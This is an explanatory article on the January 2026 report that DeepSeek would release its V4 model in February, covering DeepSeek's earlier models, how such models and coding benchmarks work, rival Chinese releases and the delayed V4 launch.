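# The January 2026 report that DeepSeek would release its V4 model in February, and what was released

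## DeepSeek before V4, and the ideas needed to follow the story

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company, based in Hangzhou, that develops large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given, and can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. V4 is the generation of models it released during 2026. On 9 January, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that V4 was only weeks away and was strong at coding. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April. In the months between, people outside the company tried to work out what V4 would be from DeepSeek's public code, research papers and many rumours. How well they could do this depended partly on DeepSeek's publishing habits and partly on some engineering that is older than V4.

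### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, was born in 1985, studied engineering at Zhejiang University and went into finance, where he applied machine learning to trading. He co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. By 2021 he was buying large numbers of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the main chips used to train AI), and he reportedly had 10,000 A100 GPUs before the United States restricted chip sales to China. High-Flyer announced a research laboratory for artificial general intelligence in April 2023 and spun it off as DeepSeek that July. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until 2026. In 2024 DeepSeek described itself as a research company with no immediate plans to commercialise its work.

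DeepSeek publishes open weights, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Companies that sell access to closed models keep the weights on their own servers. DeepSeek usually also publishes a technical report on how it built the model. It does not publish its training data. This openness helps people predict the next model. Some methods appear in DeepSeek's papers before a flagship model uses them, and its public code needs changes before it can run a new design. Once the weights are out, anyone can check a prediction against the files.

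### V3, R1 and the sell-off of January 2025

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024, and few people outside the field took much notice. According to The Decoder, the company trained it on about 2,000 GPUs, while Meta, xAI and OpenAI typically used clusters of up to 100,000.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. It has the same network as V3 and differs only in its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started from the raw version of V3, before any training in conversation, and set it problems whose answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each question and the program scored them. Training then pushed the model towards the attempts that beat the group's average and away from the others. The strength of the push is the attempt's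 score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every score equals the mean, so the question produces no push.

This raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, although nobody had first given it worked solutions. The model from that first experiment, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, the team began training with thousands of readable examples and later added further rounds on writing and general questions.

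When DeepSeek (2025) launched R1, it claimed performance on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. R1 was also much cheaper than o1. AI companies price their models by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word. A common word such as "server" is usually one token, and a rare one such as "unverifiable" may be three. VentureBeat compared R1's prices, $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, with o1's, $15 and $60. A job that reads a million tokens and writes a million would cost $75 with o1 and $2.74 with R1.

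The stock market reacted a week after the launch, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee) put the loss in market value at $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion and the previous record at about $279 billion. Dawn reported that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, the Philadelphia index of semiconductor makers 9.2 percent and Broadcom's shares 17.4 percent.

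Nvidia's share price depended on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying more of its chips. If a Chinese laboratory could match OpenAI with a small cluster and charge a twenty-seventh of the price, then perhaps the American companies had overspent and would buy less. But cheaper models can also lead to more use, and so to more demand for chips. The size of V3's cluster had already been public for a month, and R1's prices for a week. By that Monday, though, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and people who had never read a technical report had heard of the company.

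### The year without a V4

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and in August released V3.1, which could answer with or without written-out reasoning. It released the experimental V3.2-Exp on 29 September and V3.2 on 1 December. DeepSeek (2025) described V3.2 as performing at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 and as its first model to reason while using tools such as search or a code interpreter. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* traces all these models back to V3. The architecture did not change until V3.2-Exp introduced sparse attention, which processes only a selected part of the earlier text. V3.2 kept the same design.

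In September, Raschka had guessed that V3.2-Exp was preparation for a larger release. It did not top the benchmarks, and its attention needed custom code, so he thought its release would give the makers of other software time to prepare. The larger release came two months later, so his guess from DeepSeek's public work was correct. More tentatively, he suspected that DeepSeek might still be working on a separate reasoning model, R2.

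He also mentioned people on social media who were calling the team "dead" and a one-hit wonder, but he thought a year between major models was quite reasonable. By January 2026, DeepSeek had gone more than a year without a new whole-numbered version, and a successor to V3 seemed due.

That is one reason why people readily believed the talk of a launch in mid-February. The other is that R1 had come out just days before the Lunar New Year holiday of 2025, and in 2026 the holiday fell in mid-February. Tech Defused wrote of "a familiar playbook". DeepSeek does seem to release models near holidays, since V3 appeared the day after Christmas and V3.2 on the Monday after Thanksgiving. But only one of its famous launches had come at the Lunar New Year, which is too few to show much of a pattern, and past release dates are no evidence that the next model is ready.

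### How such a model works

A language model like DeepSeek's is a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. Most of the advance evidence about V4 concerned some part of this design.

Context length is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens, so a program of 10,000 lines is about 100,000 tokens. A model with a context length of 32,000 can process less than a third of that program at a time, and if a fault is in the rest, its answer about the fault will be a guess.

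Attention is the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens while it processes the current one. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In the words "The server crashed because it", the layer compares the query of "it" with the keys of the earlier tokens and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. If "server" gets 0.8 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the output for "it" is mostly the value of "server", and later layers can use the information that "it" is a machine. Because every token is compared with all the earlier ones, the amount of computation grows much faster than the length of the text. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, while a text of 10,000 tokens needs about fifty million, a hundred times as many.

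The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache. A model about to write its 1,001st token then computes one new pair and reads the rest from the cache, instead of recomputing 1,000 old keys and values. The cache grows with every token, and with long texts it can fill a GPU's memory. Since V2, in May 2024, DeepSeek has kept the cache smaller with multi-head latent attention. Raschka explains that the model compresses the keys and values before storing them and expands them when it needs them, which adds a multiplication but takes much less space.

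After attention, each layer passes the tokens through a second network, which processes each one separately. In an ordinary model, that whole network runs for every token. In a mixture of experts, it is made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models, points out that this is about one eighteenth. The router selects 8 of 256 experts, or one in 32, but the active share of the model is larger because some parts, including attention, run for every token.

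The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, and so what it costs to run the model. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts. The files of V3.2, which has the same basic design, total 690 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2*), far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A rumour that gives a model's size as a single number is therefore incomplete, and two rumours that seem to contradict each other may differ only because one gives the total and the other gives the active parameters.

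The residual connection, the simplest of these ideas, carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. If the input is 10 and the layer computes 0.3, the result is 10.3. The layer only has to compute a correction, and when none is needed, the input can pass through unchanged. Without this path, a model with many layers is very hard to train. If each of 60 layers let through only nine tenths of the signal, less than 0.2 percent of it would reach the end. One of the research papers that people later took as a clue to V4 proposes a change to this path.

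### What a coding score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Coding benchmarks come in two main kinds, and a model can do very well on one and only moderately well on the other.

Contest problems are self-contained puzzles that the model answers with a short program. The program might have to find the longest rising sequence in a list of 100,000 numbers within a second, and a computer marks it by running it on test cases. Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and LiveCodeBench supply problems of this sort. SWE-bench instead gives the model a real software repository, perhaps with thousands of files, and a report of a bug, such as a calendar function that rejects 29 February. The model has to find and fix the bug without breaking anything else, and the project's own tests check whether it has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of these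 problems that human programmers have checked for fairness. Aider's benchmark, which tests edits to existing code, is closer to SWE-bench than to contest problems.

R1 shows how far the two can diverge. These are scores that Guo and colleagues published for it, for V3 and for two American competitors:

| Test | V3 | R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 717 | 2061 |
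| LiveCodeBench (%) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 38.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 |
| Aider (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 61.7 |

Training in reasoning raised DeepSeek's model from the middle of the field on Codeforces, a programming contest site, to a rating above that of 96 percent of human competitors. The model also gained seven points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real repositories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, did far worse than R1 on Codeforces but scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified. In January 2025, either model could therefore be truthfully described as better at coding, depending on the test.

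The team explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a repair to a repository takes so long that it slows the whole training process, whereas a contest answer takes moments to mark. They expected the next version to do better at software engineering.

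## What The Information reported on 9 January 2026

The Information published its article on a Friday at 5:11 a.m. Pacific time, under the headline "DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability". The byline was "The Information Staff", without a reporter's name. Non-subscribers could read only the first two paragraphs, so most people learned of the article from summaries in other outlets, some of which changed its content.

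### The free paragraphs

The Information reported that DeepSeek would launch V4, the successor to V3, "in the coming weeks", and that the new model had strong coding ability. It cited "two people with direct knowledge of the plan". The same people said V4 had done better at coding than existing models, including Claude and GPT, in "initial tests" that DeepSeek employees ran on the company's internal benchmarks.

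Someone with direct knowledge "of the plan" might have only heard about the test results from others. This could be true of a person at a cloud company preparing to host V4, for instance. The two people may also not be independent sources, since both may have attended the same meeting.

The Information cited more people for some of its other stories about DeepSeek. It cited six in December 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and five in April 2026, when it reported that the company was looking for outside investors. The smaller number doesn't count much against the January article, because a launch date needs less support than an accusation of smuggling. The other stories also suggest that the outlet had real contacts in or near the company.

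The word "initial" also matters because a company keeps training and adjusting a model until launch, which can raise or lower its scores. More training on code might raise them, while a late change that makes the model cheaper to run might lower them. Even an accurate account of the tests might therefore describe a version of V4 that nobody outside DeepSeek would ever use.

### The paragraphs for subscribers

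DigitalToday, a Korean news site, gave one of the fullest summaries of the rest of the report. It said DeepSeek planned to release V4 around the Lunar New Year, in mid-February, but the date could change. It also said the model had made significant progress with very long coding prompts (the text a user gives a model, which in programming may include many files of existing code) and had become better at recognising patterns in data at every stage of training, without a loss of performance. One of the two sources reportedly added that users would get better organised answers, a sign of deeper reasoning and more reliable work on complex tasks.

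The warning about the date was worth taking seriously because DeepSeek's rumoured plans had slipped before. *DeepSeek’s Next Move*, a newsletter article on V4 from Recode China AI, describes earlier reports that both V4 and the reasoning model R2 would come out in the first half of 2025. Liang was reportedly dissatisfied with the results and held them back. Neither model appeared that year, and DeepSeek (2026) lists no R2 among its releases up to November 2026. So even if the two sources described the company's plan correctly in January, V4 could still have come out much later.

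The claim about long prompts is fairly clear, although it could mean either that V4 accepts longer prompts than DeepSeek's earlier models or that it makes better use of them. These are different abilities, since a model may accept an entire program and still overlook a function near the beginning when it repairs a fault near the end. "Progress" presumably meant progress over DeepSeek's own models, since the summaries mention no rival here.

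The claim about training is much harder to interpret. Developers usually train a model in stages, beginning with a large amount of general text and ending with narrower exercises, such as the checkable problems that DeepSeek used for R1. A model can lose some of what it learned earlier, so that after weeks of training on code it writes worse French. Training can also become unstable, with a sudden jump in errors that forces the engineers to return to a saved copy of the model. Or the model may stop improving as it gets more data. "Without degradation" could refer to any of these problems, and each has different remedies. The phrase seems to be an engineer's remark that lost its technical detail before it reached the reporter.

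### What the report left out

DevX's *DeepSeek Set To Debut V4 Model* noted that nobody had disclosed V4's size, training data or price. The claim about Claude and GPT lacked more important details.

The report did not name the benchmarks. R1's mixed results against Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that "better at coding" means little unless the test is known. The benchmarks were also internal to DeepSeek, which made their answers less likely to have leaked onto the internet and into a model's training data, but also meant that nobody else could run them. A team that uses the same private test every week for months tends to keep the changes that raise its score, and its model ends up with an advantage on that test over rivals' models that were not tuned to it.

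The Information reported no scores either. Suppose that an internal benchmark has 200 tasks and that V4 solves 62 percent of them while Claude solves 60 percent. The difference is four tasks, and it could disappear if someone ran the test again. A lead of 20 points would be much less likely to disappear. The number of attempts also makes a large difference, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number. A model with an even chance of solving a task will succeed half the time with one attempt, but about 94 percent of the time if it gets four and only the best one counts.

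It is also unclear which Claude and GPT models were meant, since both names cover whole families. In January 2026, Anthropic's range ran from Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model, down to the much cheaper Haiku 4.5, and beating Haiku would have been a much smaller achievement. By the time DeepSeek released its preview of V4 in April, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* compared V4 with that model, among others. The two sources would still have been right if V4 was ahead of every "existing" model in January but behind some newer ones at its launch.

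V4's size would have helped to identify the model that the employees tested. The January report treated V4 as a single model, but in April DeepSeek released it in two versions, Pro and Flash. If DeepSeek tested only one of them, a poor result from the other would not count against the claim. The number of active parameters would also have given some idea of the running cost, which matters because a model that beats Claude at a tenth of the price is more important news than one that beats it at the same price. Even a rough figure from an insider would have given people something to check the many unsourced specifications against.

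### How the claims changed

Reuters covered the report the same day. In the first version, *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, Sharma gave only the launch month and the emphasis on coding, and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN carried a longer version that put the launch in mid-February and included the claim about long prompts.

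Reuters also softened the claim about the tests. The Information wrote that V4 "outperformed" the other models, while Reuters wrote that the tests suggested V4 "could outperform" them. The change looks like ordinary caution about a story Reuters had not confirmed, but it turned a claim about past results on particular DeepSeek internal tests into one about what V4 might do in general.

Some coverage made a prediction in its headline or first sentence that The Information had not made. OODA Loop's *Insiders Say DeepSeek V4 Will Beat Claude and ChatGPT at Coding* made V4's victory sound certain in the headline, although the text attributed the claim to internal benchmarks. Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 model coming February with coding focus* said in its first sentence that DeepSeek "will launch" a model with abilities that "outperform" Claude and GPT. It explained only in the next paragraph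 that this was based on internal tests and that V4 "could" do better.

The date became more precise in much the same way. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a blog post from the day of the report, mentioned a launch "around the Lunar New Year (Feb. 17)", giving the date of the holiday in brackets. OODA Loop's summary said DeepSeek "could be targeting a release around February 17", although no new source had supplied that day. The date does not fit the precedent very well, since R1 had come out nine days before the holiday, which in 2026 would have meant 8 February. A reader who took the 17th for DeepSeek's deadline would have thought V4 late on the 18th, which was still well within "mid-February".

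Reuters and DigitalToday kept the comparison with Claude and GPT separate from the progress with very long prompts, but other writers merged the two claims. According to OODA Loop's summary, V4 beat Claude and GPT particularly on very long prompts. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, wrote much the same on 21 January, and *DeepSeek's Next Move* described the lead over the American models as specifically in long-context coding. The merged claim would require a different test, because a model can be better than Claude at short tasks and better than its own predecessor at long ones, and still be worse than Claude at long ones.

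Later articles also made the sourcing seem stronger than it was. *DeepSeek V4* described the two people with direct knowledge as "two internal sources", which makes them sound like employees. DevX took a sentence almost identical to The Information's opening and presented it as a quotation from one of them, making a reporter's summary look like a source's own words. Recode China AI credited "Reuters and The Information", although Reuters had only relayed The Information's report and had said that it could not confirm it. The evidence was still only what two unnamed people had told The Information.

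Some outlets added their own guesses. Techzine's *DeepSeek to release V4 AI model with powerful coding capabilities in February* said that V4's handling of long prompts built on the sparse attention of V3.2-Exp, and *DeepSeek V4* made the same connection. The guess was sensible because sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. But neither gave a source for it or distinguished it from The Information's claims, so a reader could easily have thought that it also came from the two insiders.

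### DeepSeek's silence

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. By then it was after nine on a Friday evening in Hangzhou, so the lack of a quick reply means little. But the company had still not confirmed a release date when Gülen wrote about it twelve days later.

A week later, The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model ahead of DeepSeek release* (2026) said DeepSeek had "teased a major release in recent weeks". The article then mentioned research papers by prominent staff, including Liang, and code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. DeepSeek regularly publishes papers and code, so "teased" was an interpretation. The company had announced nothing, but that is little evidence for or against the report, since it might have kept quiet whether or not it had a firm launch date.

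The table separates the January report's claims so that each can be checked. It also includes the broader coding claim from the retellings, because many people remembered the report that way.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's next flagship is V4 | DeepSeek releases a flagship model with that name | The next flagship has another name |
| DeepSeek plans to release it around mid-February, though the date may change | A release in the middle of February; for the plan alone, internal documents or a statement from DeepSeek | Evidence that DeepSeek had no such plan; a late release refutes only the forecast |
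| V4 beat existing Claude and GPT models in DeepSeek's internal coding tests | DeepSeek publishes the January results and names the rival versions | Those results show V4 behind |
| The released V4 beats Claude and GPT at coding (retellings only) | Higher scores than their best current models on several kinds of coding test, under equal conditions | Lower scores on those tests |
| V4 has made progress with very long coding prompts | It accepts longer prompts than V3.2, or makes fewer mistakes on long ones | It does neither |
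| V4 learns from data throughout training without degradation | Training records show steady learning and no loss of earlier skills | The records show repeated instability or lost skills |
| V4 gives better organised answers and reasons more deeply | Readers prefer its answers to V3.2's without knowing which is which, and it scores higher on reasoning tests | Readers see no improvement, or the scores do not rise |

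## The models Alibaba, Moonshot and others released while V4 was awaited

The January report said that V4 had beaten existing models, and within three weeks two Chinese rivals released new ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen3-Max-Thinking late on Monday 26 January, as Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*. Moonshot AI, a start-up that Alibaba backs, released Kimi K2.5 the next day. Several more companies launched models in February, before the Lunar New Year on the 17th. Many writers said the companies were rushing to release their models before DeepSeek did.

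### Qwen3-Max-Thinking

Alibaba Cloud said the model has more than a trillion parameters but did not say how many are active for each token. Alibaba kept the weights closed. TrendForce's *China Steps Up AI Push* (2026) reports that this disappointed some users because many smaller Qwen models are open and very popular.

The model automatically searches the web, uses its memory or runs code when needed, whereas users of earlier versions had to choose a tool before each task. It also has a "heavy" mode for hard questions. Models usually apply more computation to a question by trying it many times in parallel and combining the answers, but many of those attempts repeat the same reasoning. Alibaba's method makes fewer attempts in parallel but runs several rounds. After each round the model records what it has worked out, so that the next round can focus on what is still uncertain. Alibaba Cloud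 reported that this raised the LiveCodeBench score from 88.0 to 91.4 percent with about the same number of tokens. GPT-5.2 scored 87.7 percent in Alibaba's main table, though that is not a like-for-like comparison.

Alibaba described the model's performance on 19 benchmarks as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It came first on four, including a mathematics contest for which Alibaba listed no score for GPT or Claude. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored about five points below both GPT-5.2 and Claude.

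Outside testers reported weaker results. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gave the model 40 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. DeepSeek's V3.2, by then almost two months old, had 42. In Alibaba's own table, the new model beat V3.2 on 17 of the 19 benchmarks, so the choice of tests evidently made a large difference. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) found it good at financial tasks but worse than its predecessor, Qwen 3 Max, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. It was therefore a weak rival to V4 in coding, V4's reported strength.

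### Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 was a stronger competitor. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot published the weights under a licence that NVIDIA (2026) lists as modified MIT. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, traces the model's design to DeepSeek's V3, which Moonshot had scaled up for the earlier Kimi K2.

K2 could read only text. Moonshot trained it further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material, and the new model accepts images and video. A user can show it a recording of a website, for example, and ask for code that rebuilds the site.

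K2.5's other new feature was what Moonshot calls Agent Swarm. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools along the way. Most agents take one step at a time, which is slow when a task has many independent parts, such as looking up the same fact about 50 companies. K2.5 can divide such a task among up to 100 sub-agents that work at the same time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports a limit of 1,500 tool calls and a speedup of up to 4.5 times.

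The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the coordinator learned to do this. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as sub-agents. The coordinator was rewarded for three things: the result of the whole task, starting sub-agents, and sub-agents finishing their work. The second reward was needed because the coordinator otherwise tended to do everything itself, and the third because it could otherwise start dozens of sub-agents that did nothing useful. The team gradually reduced these two rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

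The team also measured time by the slowest sub-agent. If the coordinator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the count is 31 steps, not 53. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step halves would reduce the count to 16, while splitting the shorter jobs would save nothing. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 72.7 to 79.0 percent. Moonshot published no swarm results for SWE-bench, and a single bug is probably harder to divide among 100 sub-agents than a long list of searches.

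Alibaba and Moonshot published these scores for their own models and for that month's leading Claude and GPT models. Where their figures differ, both appear, with Alibaba's first.

| Test (%) | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.1 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 80.8 / 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 84.8 / 82.2 | 87.7 |
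| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics contest) | 92.5 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 99.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 82.4 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 40.8 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

Both Chinese models beat Claude Opus 4.5 at contest problems and lost to it at repairing software, much as R1 had against an earlier Claude a year before. K2.5 also trailed Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 50.8 to 59.3, and on two other versions of SWE-bench. It beat GPT-5.2 by a point on the version that covers several programming languages. Its clearest lead was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could search and run code.

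The LiveCodeBench row shows that small differences between models may be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 is four points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 in Alibaba's table but one point behind it in Moonshot's. In January 2026, a company could have claimed that its model "beat Claude" at contest problems partly by choosing whose figure for Claude to use.

### The February releases

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5 on 11 February. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), lists 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, with 40 billion active. GLM-5 scored 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), a point above K2.5 and about three below Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, which *GLM-5 Scales Up* compares with 47 for K2.5, 51 for GPT-5.2 and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic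 had released in the meantime.

GLM-5 uses the sparse attention of DeepSeek's V3.2, which Zhipu's engineers added to a model they had already trained with ordinary attention. They first trained only the part that selects which earlier tokens to read, then trained the whole model on 20 billion more tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used for V3.2. The team estimated that the method halves the GPU cost of handling 128,000 tokens. K2.5 was a descendant of V3, so the two strongest open models V4 would have to beat both drew a good deal on DeepSeek's published work.

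MiniMax, a Shanghai company, put M2.5 on its overseas website the same evening. The model is much smaller, at 230 billion parameters. Raschka found it slightly ahead of GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified but behind it on the broader Artificial Analysis index, and thought its low price explained much of its popularity. He also noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, although users found 4.6 better. He suspected that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models. If so, the gaps of a few points between K2.5, GLM-5, M2.5 and Claude may not reflect much difference in quality.

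On 14 February ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced Doubao 2.0, the new model behind China's most widely used chatbot. According to Reuters's *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026), the company said the "pro" version matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at about a tenth of the cost. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, had already gone viral that week. Alibaba followed on 15 February with Qwen 3.5, an open model that accepts images and has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It ranked third among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, behind GLM-5 and K2.5, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). At a context of 256,000 tokens, Qwen 3.5 produces text 19 times as fast as Qwen3-Max.

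### Whether they hurried because of DeepSeek

When K2.5 came out, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils new AI model ahead of DeepSeek release* described "a rush by China's biggest AI players" to launch before DeepSeek. On 12 February another Bloomberg story, published in The Star as *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026), said that companies were rushing out products to "preempt" it. Neither article named a source for the motive. Recode China AI wrote that the timing "wasn't coincidental" and argued that no laboratory could risk waiting while V4 was rumoured, which is also an inference. Reuters wrote more cautiously that the launch of Doubao 2.0 was "likely aimed" at avoiding a repeat of 2025, when DeepSeek surprised ByteDance and Alibaba.

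The companies' own documents contain no evidence for this explanation. Moonshot's and Alibaba's launch posts mention DeepSeek's models only for comparison, and Zhipu's report adds only that GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's methods. But this is weak evidence against the explanation, since a company would be unlikely to announce that it had rushed a release for fear of a competitor.

Some reports cited sources for the companies' plans, but not for their motives. On 29 January The Information cited two people with direct knowledge who said that ByteDance would release three models in February, and presented this as part of a contest between ByteDance and Alibaba. TrendForce's *ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek Reportedly Ready February Model Launches, Fueling China’s AI Race* (2026) relayed a similar account, in which Alibaba planned a holiday marketing campaign against Doubao. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies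 rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* relayed a sourced South China Morning Post report that would have given rivals less reason to hurry if they had heard the same news. It said that DeepSeek was apparently planning only a smaller update because the training of its next major model was behind schedule.

The January report came out only 18 days before K2.5. Moonshot could hardly have trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, taught it to coordinate sub-agents and tested it in that time. GLM-5, which was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, came out two weeks after K2.5, and it could hardly have been developed in response to the report either. At most, the companies could have released nearly finished models earlier than planned, perhaps by skipping some final testing. That is quite possible, but nobody produced an earlier release schedule to show that they did.

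The Lunar New Year holiday explains much of the timing of these releases without reference to DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) noted that "a slew of Chinese AI players" had released updates before the 2025 holiday, when few of them had much reason to fear DeepSeek. People have time to try a new app during the break, and the companies spent heavily to reach them. Alibaba put 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) into coupons for users of its Qwen app, whose daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million. ByteDance sponsored the state broadcaster's New Year gala and, as The Information reported, offered 100,000 prizes, including robots and electric cars. The holiday explains the Doubao and Qwen releases better than the release of GLM-5, which Zhipu aimed mainly at programmers. The two explanations also overlap, since the success of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 had shown how much attention a launch at that time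 of year could get.

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot also had investors to impress, and would have wanted a successful new model that winter whatever DeepSeek did. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, raising $558 million and $620 million respectively, according to The Standard, and Zhipu was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Zhipu's shares rose about 70 percent in the week it launched GLM-5, though JPMorgan had also begun covering the company, which may have contributed. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of up to $5 billion.

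These companies also released models often. Moonshot had released K2 in July and K2 Thinking in November (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*), so a new version in January was not surprising. Zhipu released GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December. Both companies' newest models came after a shorter gap, which would fit a hurried launch, but two or three intervals are too few to show that anything unusual had happened. Companies outside China, which had no Lunar New Year campaign to prepare for, were just as busy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models in February, and the American start-up Arcee AI began releasing its open Trinity Large on the same day as K2.5.

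ByteDance and Alibaba, which had been embarrassed a year earlier, probably had DeepSeek in mind, and this may have affected which day or week they chose for their releases. The holiday and the companies' normal pace are enough to explain the rest of the timing. Even with proof that the rivals had rushed, outsiders would have learned little about V4, because the rivals may have only read the same news as everyone else. For example, when The Standard carried Reuters' list of launches meant to draw attention away from DeepSeek, its source for V4's imminent arrival was The Information.

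## The missed February date and the releases of April and August

DeepSeek had not released V4 by the Lunar New Year, on 17 February 2026. It released a preview on 24 April and official versions on 31 July and 13 August. In the meantime, journalists kept reporting new launch dates, some of which were right.

### The dates before the preview

The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), published six days after the January report, left open whether the next model would be V4 or the reasoning model R2.

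Around 2 February the same newspaper reported that only a minor upgrade to V3 would come before the holiday, contradicting the February date. The delayed flagship was to have a trillion parameters. Newsquawk's *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3* attributed the report to "sources", while The Decoder cited a single source, who blamed the delay on the model's growing size.

This report turned out to be correct. On 14 February, Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot could now take in a million tokens. This was presumably the minor upgrade. It isn't in DeepSeek's list of releases, which has nothing between V3.2 on 1 December and the V4 preview. On 18 February, ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) noted that the company had made no official announcement.

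The next predicted date was the first week of March. On 23 February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior Trump administration official who expected the model "as soon as next week". The Financial Times published a similar report on 28 February, according to Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026). People familiar with the matter had told the newspaper that V4 was due the following week, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* added that the launch would come before the annual meetings of China's parliament, which began on 4 March.

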